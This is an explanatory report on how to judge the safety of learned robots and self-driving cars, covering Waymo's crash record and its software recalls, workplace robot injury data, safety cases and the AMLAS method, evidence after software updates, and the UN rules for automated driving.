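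Even people who know about an update may misjudge it. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked 280 people to correct a simulated agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each of five rounds, the agent received an updated policy, which could be better or worse. Participants who saw the old and new policies side by side in the situation they had just corrected judged 42.0% of harmful updates correctly. Those who saw them in a situation chosen because the policies' scores differed most judged 72.7% correctly. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations they were shown.

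If a care home repeats a failed hand-over after the robot is updated, a good result could therefore mislead staff. They would learn more from seeing the situations in which the old and new versions behave most differently, which engineers could look for in simulation.

Relearning by experience takes time. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people who had received several confident wrong answers from an AI became worse at judging when it was right, and began to improve again only after about 25 further examples. They also continued to bet less on its answers. Relearning could take far longer with a reliable robot, because its failures are rare. If the robot fails once in 1,000 hand-overs and a care worker sees 20 a day, she will see about one failure every ten working weeks, and another update may arrive before she has noticed any pattern.

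### Trust without better forecasts

Explanations can make people trust a machine more without making them much better at supervising it. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* reports that drivers trusted a partially automated car more when an interface showed its reliability and limits. The interface improved their driving only slightly, had small effects on their understanding of the system, and was more mentally demanding to use. A manufacturer that judged such a display by surveying drivers' trust could therefore report a success with little gain in safety.

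A better test is whether staff can forecast the outcome of individual hand-overs more accurately than someone who knows only the robot's average success rate. Few studies come close to that test in a real workplace. Most participants who made forecasts were recruited online and spent around half an hour with recordings, games or grid worlds. Care workers would have months of practice with one robot, which could improve their forecasts or make them less watchful. *But where are you going*, a paper on mobile robots in industry, notes that most research on robot motion takes place in laboratories or public spaces, and that different factors may matter more at work. None of these experiments followed trained staff through weeks of work beside a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, so they can't show how well an experienced operator would foresee its failures.

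## Records from deployed robots and vehicles

Robots already in use provide evidence that laboratories cannot. Their records cover dazzling sunlight, badly marked roadworks and impatient drivers as often as these really occur, and over far more hours than any trial. But nobody controls the conditions, so fair comparisons are hard, and the evidence is available only once the robot is operating among the public. Self-driving cars have the longest public record, most of it from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company.

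### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the number of crashes they had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

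| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

A smaller example shows how such intervals are calculated. Suppose driverless cars had 10 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 30. The ratio is 0.33, but the count of 10 depends partly on chance. If crashes happen independently, a fleet that averaged 4.8 crashes over that distance would have 10 or more 2.5% of the time, and a fleet that averaged 18.4 would have 10 or fewer 2.5% of the time. Dividing both averages by 30 gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 0.16 to 0.61, or a reduction of 39% to 84%. The intervals in the table use the same calculation and treat the human benchmark as exact, although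 it is uncertain too.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that this paper found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newer data fit this pattern, with 15 injury crashes in such collisions against 404 expected. The improvement is smallest in front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo had 88 injury crashes against 169 expected. Front-to-rear collisions now account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

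Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently reached a similar result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that from 2021 to 2024 driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

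### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's benchmark starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because, when two human drivers collide, the mileage total includes both vehicles' miles. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

Human drivers also report crashes less completely than operators of automated vehicles, who must report even minor ones to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo assumes that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers, so it counts every 100 reported crashes as about 147. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so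 those two comparisons probably understate its reductions slightly.

Teoh and colleagues filtered the automated-vehicle figures and left the human ones unadjusted. They began with 1,692 reports from all operators, which described 977 separate incidents. After they removed events that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or occurred under manual driving, 736 remained. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, which left 159 crashes. That judgment is subjective. For example, they assumed that a crash would probably not have led to a police report if someone complained of pain but left the scene.

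Of the 159 crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered almost 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag compares this with 900,509 crashes by human drivers in about 222 billion miles. That is about 1.3 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.1 for human drivers. Austin was the only city where Waymo did worse than human drivers, by 4%, but it had driven just 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, too few to support any conclusion.

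The two analyses differ most on San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes. They count different outcomes over different years, which may explain much of the gap, but the benchmark probably matters too. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area. Waymo weighted its benchmark towards dense streets, which gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the rate in Phoenix. Even if the true human rate were half that, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would still be 80%.

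### What the averages leave open

The comparison covers only surface streets, although Waymo's cars now also use freeways. None of the five cities gets much snow. Crashes are more common late at night, but the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, which is reasonable for judging whether the taxis improve on current traffic but sets a lower bar than a sober driver in a new car would. Insurance data partly address this objection, since over 25 million miles Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

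Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger, and that this accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often automated and human crashes caused injuries. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. This is a good reason to think the lower crash rate is real, even if empty seats exaggerate the reduction in injuries.

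Deaths are too rare to show yet whether robotaxis are less deadly than human drivers. RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers, and by June 2026 Waymo's cars had not quite driven that far. Waymo therefore counts fatal crashes among serious injuries instead of reporting them separately. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argued in January that the question was still open. The IIHS results from July make that hard to maintain for injuries, but it is still true for deaths.

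Another limitation, which matters more for learned robots than for ordinary cars, is that Waymo pools the miles from every software release, because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group. The average therefore covers many software versions, most of which are no longer in use, and a fault that appeared last month would hardly change it.

### Operators that publish crashes but not miles

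Of the 159 crashes that IIHS judged reportable, 50 involved Cruise (General Motors' former robotaxi company), 10 Zoox and 10 other operators. These counts can't show which company is safest, because only Waymo publishes the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

Jang included every operator by comparing the types of crash they had rather than the number. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of automated cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, between a fifth and just over half as large. In serious rear-end collisions, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind, whereas the two were equally common for human drivers. But a company's cars could crash far too often even if their mix of crash types looked normal.

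The reports are easy to misread. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who searches for "none" finds almost only Waymo crashes. Towing is also a poor sign of damage. The federal files record 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other party did, probably because companies tow any car that can't resume driving by itself.

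Operators also write the accounts of their own crashes. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one, which describes a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach and hitting a cyclist, whose bicycle then struck a stationary Waymo. The public version blanks out the exact day and the street, so an outsider would struggle to check it. When Jang had a language model read such accounts, the model recognised the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact indicated that it was.

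### School buses

In September 2025 Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States while the bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. The new release changed how they predicted what other road users were about to do, and the software in some cars then determined that they were blocking a school bus and should move on. Each part may have been reasonable by itself, but the combination caused cars to pass buses while children were getting off.

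On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus. The public learned of the problem when WXIA-TV, a local television station, showed a car driving around a bus in Atlanta. According to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, a media report of such a case prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company finished updating the fleet on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December.

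None of these cases caused a collision, so they wouldn't have appeared in crash statistics. They were also rare. Waymo knew of 12 related police citations over seven weeks in which its cars drove about two million miles a week, or roughly one citation per million miles. An engineer could have ridden along for a year without seeing a violation. In Austin, the evidence came from cameras the school district had mounted on its buses.

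The update did not end the violations. Education Week (2026) reported in January that the Austin district had documented 23 violations, some after the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes a violation on 12 January. The car stopped correctly, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The software fix may have worked as intended here, since the error came from the remote assistant, who was supposed to be the safeguard.

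On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after the remedy. The period after it was also much longer than the period before, so the monthly rate may still have fallen. For example, if there had been 12 incidents in the two months before the remedy and 20 in the ten months after, most would have come later even though the monthly rate had fallen by two-thirds. Outsiders can't calculate the actual rates because the total number of incidents is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. Nor has anyone published how often the cars meet a stopped school bus. Waymo told reporters that it has had no school-bus citation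 since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act. The available evidence shows that the remedy was incomplete, but it doesn't show that the remedy failed.

### Floods and construction zones

Two other recalls show how operators discover the limits of a fleet's operational domain. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo narrowed the domain the same day by keeping its cars away from places and weather where fast roads might flood. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy for how the cars handle floods when it filed the recall in May.

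The other problem recurred in a different form. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software in mid-June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

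Seven cars making the same mistake on one day also makes the published intervals less reliable, because their calculation assumes that crashes happen independently. If failures cluster like this, the true uncertainty is wider than the published interval, and most of the clusters may not have happened yet.

### Factory arms, delivery robots and humanoids

No other kind of robot has a public record comparable to that of automated vehicles. NHTSA's reporting order covers vehicles on public roads, so it excludes warehouse robots, humanoids and most of the small delivery robots that use pavements. For robots at work, the main American source is the injury reports that all employers must file. They must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration about a worker's death within eight hours, and about an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. This rule covers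 injuries from any equipment, including humanoids in factories, but when a robot injures someone in a private home, there is no employer to file a report.

Researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. In most of them, a stationary robot struck the worker, often during maintenance. In severe-injury reports from 2015 to 2022, researchers identified 77 robot accidents, 54 with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones. The stationary robots mostly severed fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while the mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet.

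Hardly any of this evidence bears on learned policies. Most of the robots involved probably followed fixed programs, and the reports don't reliably record how a robot was controlled. The accident rate is also unknown, because nobody publishes how many hours robots work near people. If American robots worked 100 million such hours in those eight years, 77 accidents would be about one per 1.3 million hours, but if they worked a billion, the rate would be a tenth of that. Companies sometimes publish output figures, such as the 100 million packages that Ambi Robotics' machines have sorted, but a package count doesn't show how long people stood within reach. For humanoids, the public evidence consists mostly of isolated incidents, such as the Unitree H1 that lost control during testing, and shipment numbers, which don't measure use.

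### What a useful log contains

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that IIHS wants NHTSA to require every operator to disclose its mileage, and that Waymo supports better reporting. For robots that don't travel far, hours near people would be a better measure than miles. The log also has to separate the time a robot worked alone from the time someone supervised it or controlled it remotely, because help can hide the policy's weaknesses. Suppose a tea robot serves 10,000 cups and spills 12, a rate of 0.12%. Remote operators took over for 400 of those cups. If half of the 400 would have spilled without help, the policy's own rate is about 2.1%, and a care home whose internet connection is too poor for remote help might see a rate close to that.

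The log should record the reason, time and result of each intervention. The school-bus case shows why it should also record advice, such as a question sent to a remote assistant and the answer. NHTSA's form has a single category for remote personnel, which doesn't distinguish someone who steers the car from someone who gives it advice.

Near misses matter because they outnumber injuries and reveal faults before anyone gets hurt. A log could record every time the robot came within a set distance of a person above a set speed, or broke a rule without touching anything. It should also count the situations in which these failures could have happened. Anyone could calculate whether Waymo's November 2025 fix had helped if they knew how many stopped school buses its cars met before and after it. The log must also record the software version, or an improvement in one release will mask a new fault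 in the next.

### Rates, limits and single actions

Field data are most useful for predicting failure rates. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five areas, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Some of these figures are imprecise; Atlanta's, for example, is based on about seven crashes. Still, one could have predicted the other rates to within a factor of two from the Phoenix rate alone. A care home would want similar stability from a robot tested elsewhere. However, Waymo chose its cities, and none has winters like Minneapolis's, so its crash rate may be less stable in other places.

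The same records are a poor guide to a robot's limits. They cover the conditions in which the fleet has already worked, and they usually reveal a limit when a robot exceeds it. The average injury rate gave no sign that floods, construction cones or school buses would cause problems. Waymo has still expanded because its harm rates were low and it corrected problems quickly, even though it could not predict where its cars would fail. This is evidence against any version of the milestone claim that requires makers to know all of a robot's limits before wide deployment.

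Single actions are even harder to predict from these records. According to NHTSA, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, after the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The company's record of 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes was accurate and useful to a city council, but the crossing guard on that street couldn't have used it to predict whether this car would stop in time.

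## Safety cases and evidence that survives a software update

A robot's test results and field record describe the software version that produced them, which its maker may replace every few weeks. To judge whether old results still apply after an update, engineers need to know which claim each result was meant to support. They record this in a safety case, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

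### A small safety case for a warehouse robot

Suppose a mobile robot carries boxes around a warehouse. The top claim might be that it is acceptably safe at up to 1.5 metres per second, in this building, on dry floors and among trained staff. The robot can hit someone only if it detects them too late, detects them but fails to stop, or works in conditions the tests didn't cover. This reasoning is the argument, and it splits the top claim into three sub-claims.

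| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot detects people in time | 3,000 staged encounters with no late detection |
| It stops before touching anyone it has detected | A proof of the braking rule, and measured stopping distances with a full load |
| It works only in the stated conditions | Tests of the software that keeps it out of the wet loading bay, and site inspections |

By the rule of three, the staged encounters give 95% confidence that the robot detects people too late in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. Whether that rate is low enough depends on a risk target. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that engineers base such targets on the performance of an existing system, standards, or the views of experts and users.

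Suppose that everyone in the staged encounters stood or walked, while staff in the warehouse often crouch to reach the lowest shelf. If the detector misses crouching people, the claim about detection is false, and so is the top claim, even though all 3,000 results are correct. Engineers can test the detector with crouching people, or keep the robot out of any aisle where someone is working on the low shelves.

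Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes the most widely used notation, in which claims branch into sub-claims until each one rests on evidence, and separate boxes hold assumptions and justifications. "People stand or walk" belongs in an assumption box. A reviewer who saw it there would probably think of the low shelves, but it will be in the diagram only if someone noticed the assumption.

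### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component, such as the warehouse robot's person detector. Each of its six stages ends with a written piece of the argument, and engineers return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem.

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the robot's safety requirements the component must meet. If a laser scanner also detects people, the learned detector can carry less of the burden. In a driving example from Hawkins and colleagues, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away.

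2. **Safety requirements.** Engineers turn this into something they can measure. In the driving example, the box that the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. Other requirements cover robustness, such as recognising a person in any pose.

3. **Data management.** The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations to cover. Engineers seldom have examples of them all, so they record the gaps and explain why each is tolerable. They also split the data into a set for training, a set for the developers' own tests and a verification set that the developers never see.

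4. **Model learning.** Developers train several candidate models, log the reasons for their choices and pick the one that best balances the requirements.

5. **Verification.** A separate team tests the chosen model on the hidden data, concentrating on difficult cases, and may also use mathematical proofs.

6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the robot, test the whole machine and monitor the assumptions behind the argument. A car whose pedestrian detector needs daylight, for example, can measure the light and hand control to the driver at dusk.

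AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to policies that learn by trial and error. These policies have no fixed data set, so the adapted version replaces AMLAS's three data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification.

The test case was a simulated delivery vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle and limit its time in zones that could damage its goods. The vehicle passed the developers' 1,000 random trials. The verification team then ran 500 more random trials and 250 in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle.

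| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches its goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends no more than 20 time steps in risky zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collides in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle failed two requirements near the obstacle and that its developers should return to the third stage. The trials could have shown a failure where there was none and missed a real one elsewhere. With 250 trials, a vehicle whose true rate is 60% could easily score 57.6% by chance. An average of 15.5 steps in risky zones doesn't show that every mission stayed below 20, so the vehicle may have broken that requirement from random starts as well.

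### What each change invalidates

Freezing a robot's software would keep the safety evidence valid for longer, but it isn't safe where new objects and situations keep appearing. The National Academies report argues that robots in such places need an "outer loop", in which engineers detect what is unfamiliar, collect data on it and retrain the system. Updates are therefore part of keeping these robots safe, even though each one undermines some of the evidence for their safety.

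| What changes | Evidence now in doubt | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| The learned model | Proofs about the network, measured failure rates, alarm thresholds based on the network's internal values | Braking tests, proofs about a separate speed limiter |
| Cameras, brakes or tyres | Detection tests after a camera change, stopping distances after a brake or tyre change | Tests of parts that don't depend on the new hardware |
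| The site | Failure rates, corrections to the simulator, the list of hazards | Proofs about the software, if their assumptions still hold |
| The people nearby | Assumptions about how they move, and studies of whether they can predict the robot | Measurements of the robot alone |

The last row is easy to overlook because the manufacturer has changed nothing. Staff who learn that the robot always stops may start stepping in front of it to save time. The tests were based on people keeping clear, so the robot would then face more sudden encounters than the evidence covers.

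Under AMLAS, the safety assurance method developed by Hawkins and colleagues, engineers have to repeat the deployment stage for every update. If the model itself has changed, they also have to repeat its verification. A full AMLAS process produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), so a company that updates its robots monthly needs a quick way to find out which items are out of date.

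### Tracing and regenerating evidence

The simplest aid is a record of the software, settings, test scenario and hardware that produced each result, known as its provenance. Ortega and colleagues stored this information as a searchable network of links. An engineer can use it to look up which files went into a test or how often the robot failed in each scenario. If a setting changes, the engineer can also find the results that depended on it.

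Their simulated robot made 4,000 runs, ten in each of 400 configurations, and failed 290 times. Eighty of the failures came from eight configurations that started the robot too close to a wall, so they reflect the test setup more than the robot's navigation. Leaving those configurations out lowers the failure rate from about 7% to 5%. In two other configurations, the robot hit the same obstacle in 19 of 20 runs despite having room to pass. An engineer would want to repeat these runs after an update. Setting up records of such tests takes a lot of work, and robotics has few shared terms for describing tests, so one company's records may be hard for another to use.

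Descriptions of how components fit together need version numbers too. Zheng and colleagues recommend versioning the contracts between perception and control and updating them along with the model, its training data and the operational domain.

Yan and colleagues go further and regenerate some of the evidence automatically. Their method uses RoboChart, a language for describing a robot's control software as a set of states and the events that move it between them. An engineer enters each requirement in a structured template. Software translates it into a formal statement, runs a checking tool and attaches the result to the matching claim in the safety case. When the design changes, the engineer reruns the process and the new result replaces the old one, even if the design now fails the check.

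One of the four examples is a robot that carries mail between eight offices. Its battery holds 20 units and each move uses one. The probability of running out of power at any given office must be below 50%. The tool confirmed this for all eight offices, taking about 40 seconds for each. If engineers changed how the robot chooses its next office, they could repeat the full check in about five minutes.

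Entering a requirement takes five to ten minutes but saves three to ten minutes of writing the formal statement by hand and one or two of updating the safety case. The method therefore takes about as long as working by hand the first time and saves time on later versions. But the largest design in the study had only 25 states, and the method checks designs, not neural networks. For the warehouse robot, it could regenerate evidence about when the fallback controller takes over, but not about whether the detector detects a crouching person.

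### Regression tests and safety performance indicators

For the learned parts, engineers mostly rely on regression testing, in which they rerun earlier tests on the new version to check that what used to work still does. In ordinary software, they can often tell which tests a change might affect, so they can rerun only those. But retraining can alter a network's response to any input, so they have to rerun every test.

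Random variation makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose the old and new versions of a policy both succeed in 90% of attempts at every scenario, and engineers run each version once in each of 1,000 scenarios. In about 90 scenarios (0.9 × 0.1 × 1,000), the old version will succeed and the new one will fail by chance. Engineers need repeated runs to distinguish these chance failures from real regressions.

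An updated robot can score higher overall and still have new faults, so engineers have to compare it with the previous version scenario by scenario. Developers also learn something about the hidden tests whenever a release fails, so after many releases they may have tuned the robot to pass them. The verification team therefore has to keep adding new cases.

Safety performance indicators are measurements used after deployment to find evidence against the safety case. Each has a threshold tied to a particular claim. In the warehouse, the laser scanner could record every person whom the camera's detector noticed too late. If the robot meets 5,000 people a month and the claim of fewer than one late detection in 1,000 is true, late detections should average fewer than five a month. Even with an average of five, 11 or more would occur by chance in only about 1.4% of months, so a count that high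 would be good reason to reject the claim.

An indicator helps only if someone acts on it. Waymo's monitoring recorded its first school-bus violation eight weeks before the company finished updating the fleet. Operators can avoid such a delay by deciding beforehand what the robots must stop doing when an indicator crosses its threshold. Indicators also work poorly for very rare harms, because the first event that disproves the safety claim may be a death.

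### Carrying over confidence from an earlier version

Engineers can use evidence from an old version of a system to assess a new one if they have reason to think the new version is at least as good. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this with the old system's failure history. The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state only the few beliefs they can defend, then calculate the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

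In a simplified example, the warehouse robot's old software had 30,000 encounters with people and no late detections, so engineers are about 95% sure that its rate of late detections is below one in 10,000. They are also 90% sure that the new version is no worse. At worst, the 5% and 10% doubts don't overlap and add up to 15%, so the engineers can be at least 85% sure that the new version's rate is also below one in 10,000.

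They want to be 95% sure of a weaker claim, that the new version's rate is below one in 1,000. The most pessimistic assumption is an 85% chance that the rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 15% chance that it is just above one in 1,000. After n encounters without a late detection, their confidence in the claim is

0.85 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.85 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.15 × 0.999ⁿ).

This reaches 95% after about 1,350 encounters, less than half of the 3,000 they would need without the old record. But if they are only 60% sure that the new version is no worse, they start from 55% instead of 85% and need about 3,050 encounters, so the old record no longer reduces the number they need.

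So the method depends on how well engineers can justify "no worse", which is difficult for a retrained network. After Bansal's team retrained the hospital model, it did better overall but got many cases wrong that it used to get right. Engineers can't use the calculation to find out whether their own update has introduced similar errors.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that the same reasoning can apply to an unchanged system in a new environment, such as a second warehouse. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that the most pessimistic assumptions for one question may differ from those for another, so an answer that is conservative about one risk may not be conservative about others.

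Engineers can limit the damage from a wrong judgment about an update by releasing it in stages. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes an argument by Bishop and colleagues that makers of self-driving cars can't avoid "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation on a small scale justifies operation on a larger one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports a formal version, which calculates how likely the cars are to operate without a failure for a limited future period. A warehouse company might update five robots for a month, then 50, then all 500. People near the first five robots bear more of the risk, so it makes sense to start where extra staff can watch.

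### Change plans approved in advance

An outside approval can lapse when the software changes, even if the engineers are satisfied. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration addresses this with the "predetermined change control plan", which Congress wrote into law in late 2022. A manufacturer can submit a plan with the device that describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the agreed method. Other significant changes still need a new review.

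A plan for the warehouse robot might let its maker retrain the detector on new images if the new version passes the agreed tests on fresh data and causes no new failures in scenarios involving people. Raising the speed limit or moving the robot to a hospital would fall outside the plan. The plan makes updates more predictable for a regulator, who knows in advance what may change and what evidence will accompany it, but the effects of retraining remain as hard to predict as before. If the agreed tests don't include crouching people, an update could make the robot worse at detecting them and still comply with the plan.

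### Criticisms of safety cases

People who have to show that a machine is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe. Defenders of safety cases reply that this one was badly made, and that independent reviewers should be paid to look for doubts. AMLAS provides some of this independence by separating verification from development. A separate team found the delivery vehicle's weakness near obstacles, although Imrie and colleagues designed that example to demonstrate their own method.

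Outsiders usually can't check the argument, because companies keep their safety cases and test data confidential. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* shows that a complete safety case can be published, in this instance for a learned component that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake. But SMIRK is a research system, and a company with competitors has more reason to keep its system's weaknesses private. Showing the full case to an independent assessor is a reasonable compromise, though the public then has to trust the assessor.

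A more practical objection is that updating a safety case is a lot of work, especially for small companies. Automation helps where engineers can state requirements formally, and a clear safety argument lets them leave alone the branches that a change doesn't affect. Neither removes the cost of new physical trials, which is often the largest expense.

There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, and this is the hardest criticism of them to answer. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people, but it also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, so any later improvement can't be credited to safety cases alone. Their value for robots rests mainly on the plausible idea that people find more mistakes in reasoning when it is written down.

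### Robots that keep learning

These remedies assume that one version stays in use long enough for engineers to test it, which isn't true of a robot that keeps learning in the warehouse. If each of 100 robots adjusts its own policy every night, the fleet goes through 36,500 versions a year. A robot that meets 200 people a day needs 15 days to reach 3,000 encounters, and by then it has changed 15 times. Pooling the fleet's results doesn't solve this, because the robots no longer share a policy.

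Most makers can avoid the problem by collecting data continuously but releasing new versions only after testing. The new version can first run in the background while the old one controls the robot, which Hawkins and colleagues call a shadow deployment. This gives up some of the benefit of learning on the spot, since a robot that handles a new type of box badly may not improve until the next release.

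Yan and colleagues suggest that a robot could instead update its own safety case and reject any change that breaks a claim. In one of their examples, a robot unscrews laptop screens and adapts its plan when it finds an unfamiliar type of screw. Checking its small state machines after each adaptation is feasible. Nobody has shown how to do the same for a large neural network, where each night's learning would need new statistical evidence and might damage existing skills.

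Engineers can already put fixed limits around what a robot learns. A verified speed limiter and braking routine remain valid whatever the policy learns, provided that the robot can't modify them and still detects people reliably. But these limits leave much of the robot's behaviour unconstrained. It might learn that the quickest route passes close behind people at the low shelves, and take it without exceeding its speed limit. Staff used to its old route would then expect it in the wrong place.

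## What evidence regulators and standards bodies accept

The evidence of safety that the law requires from a manufacturer depends heavily on the kind of machine. The new UN rules for self-driving cars rely mainly on a written argument that an authority reviews. China's humanoid standards set minimum success rates. In aviation, where safety rules are strictest, the standard for learned components is still a draft.

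### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle standards, adopted the first global rules for cars that drive themselves. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules cover any system that does all the driving within its operational domain. They apply even if the driver can look away on a motorway but has to take over on request. They do not cover driver aids such as adaptive cruise control.

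The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the manufacturer has to show this in several ways. One is to have a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding hazards, approving releases and responding to reported problems. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the January draft, these procedures must cover the car's whole life and undergo periodic independent audits. The audits examine the company more than the car. For example, an auditor might ask who can block a release after a failed braking test, and whether that person has ever done so.

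The manufacturer also submits a safety case, an argument that the car is free of unreasonable risk in its stated domain. The supporting tests must combine simulation, a test track and public roads, which is known as multi-pillar testing. Simulation can run thousands of variations of a child running into the road, the track shows whether the real brakes perform as simulated, and public roads expose the car to situations the testers did not plan. The authority judges whether the simulator is credible and may demand further tests. Once the car is on sale, the manufacturer must monitor it, report safety-relevant events to the authority and use them to update its list of hazards. The car must store data that investigators can retrieve.

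The draft rules set no maximum crash rate or minimum test distance. They state that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and that the system should reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. According to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the approach relies more on the management system, the safety case and reports from use than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

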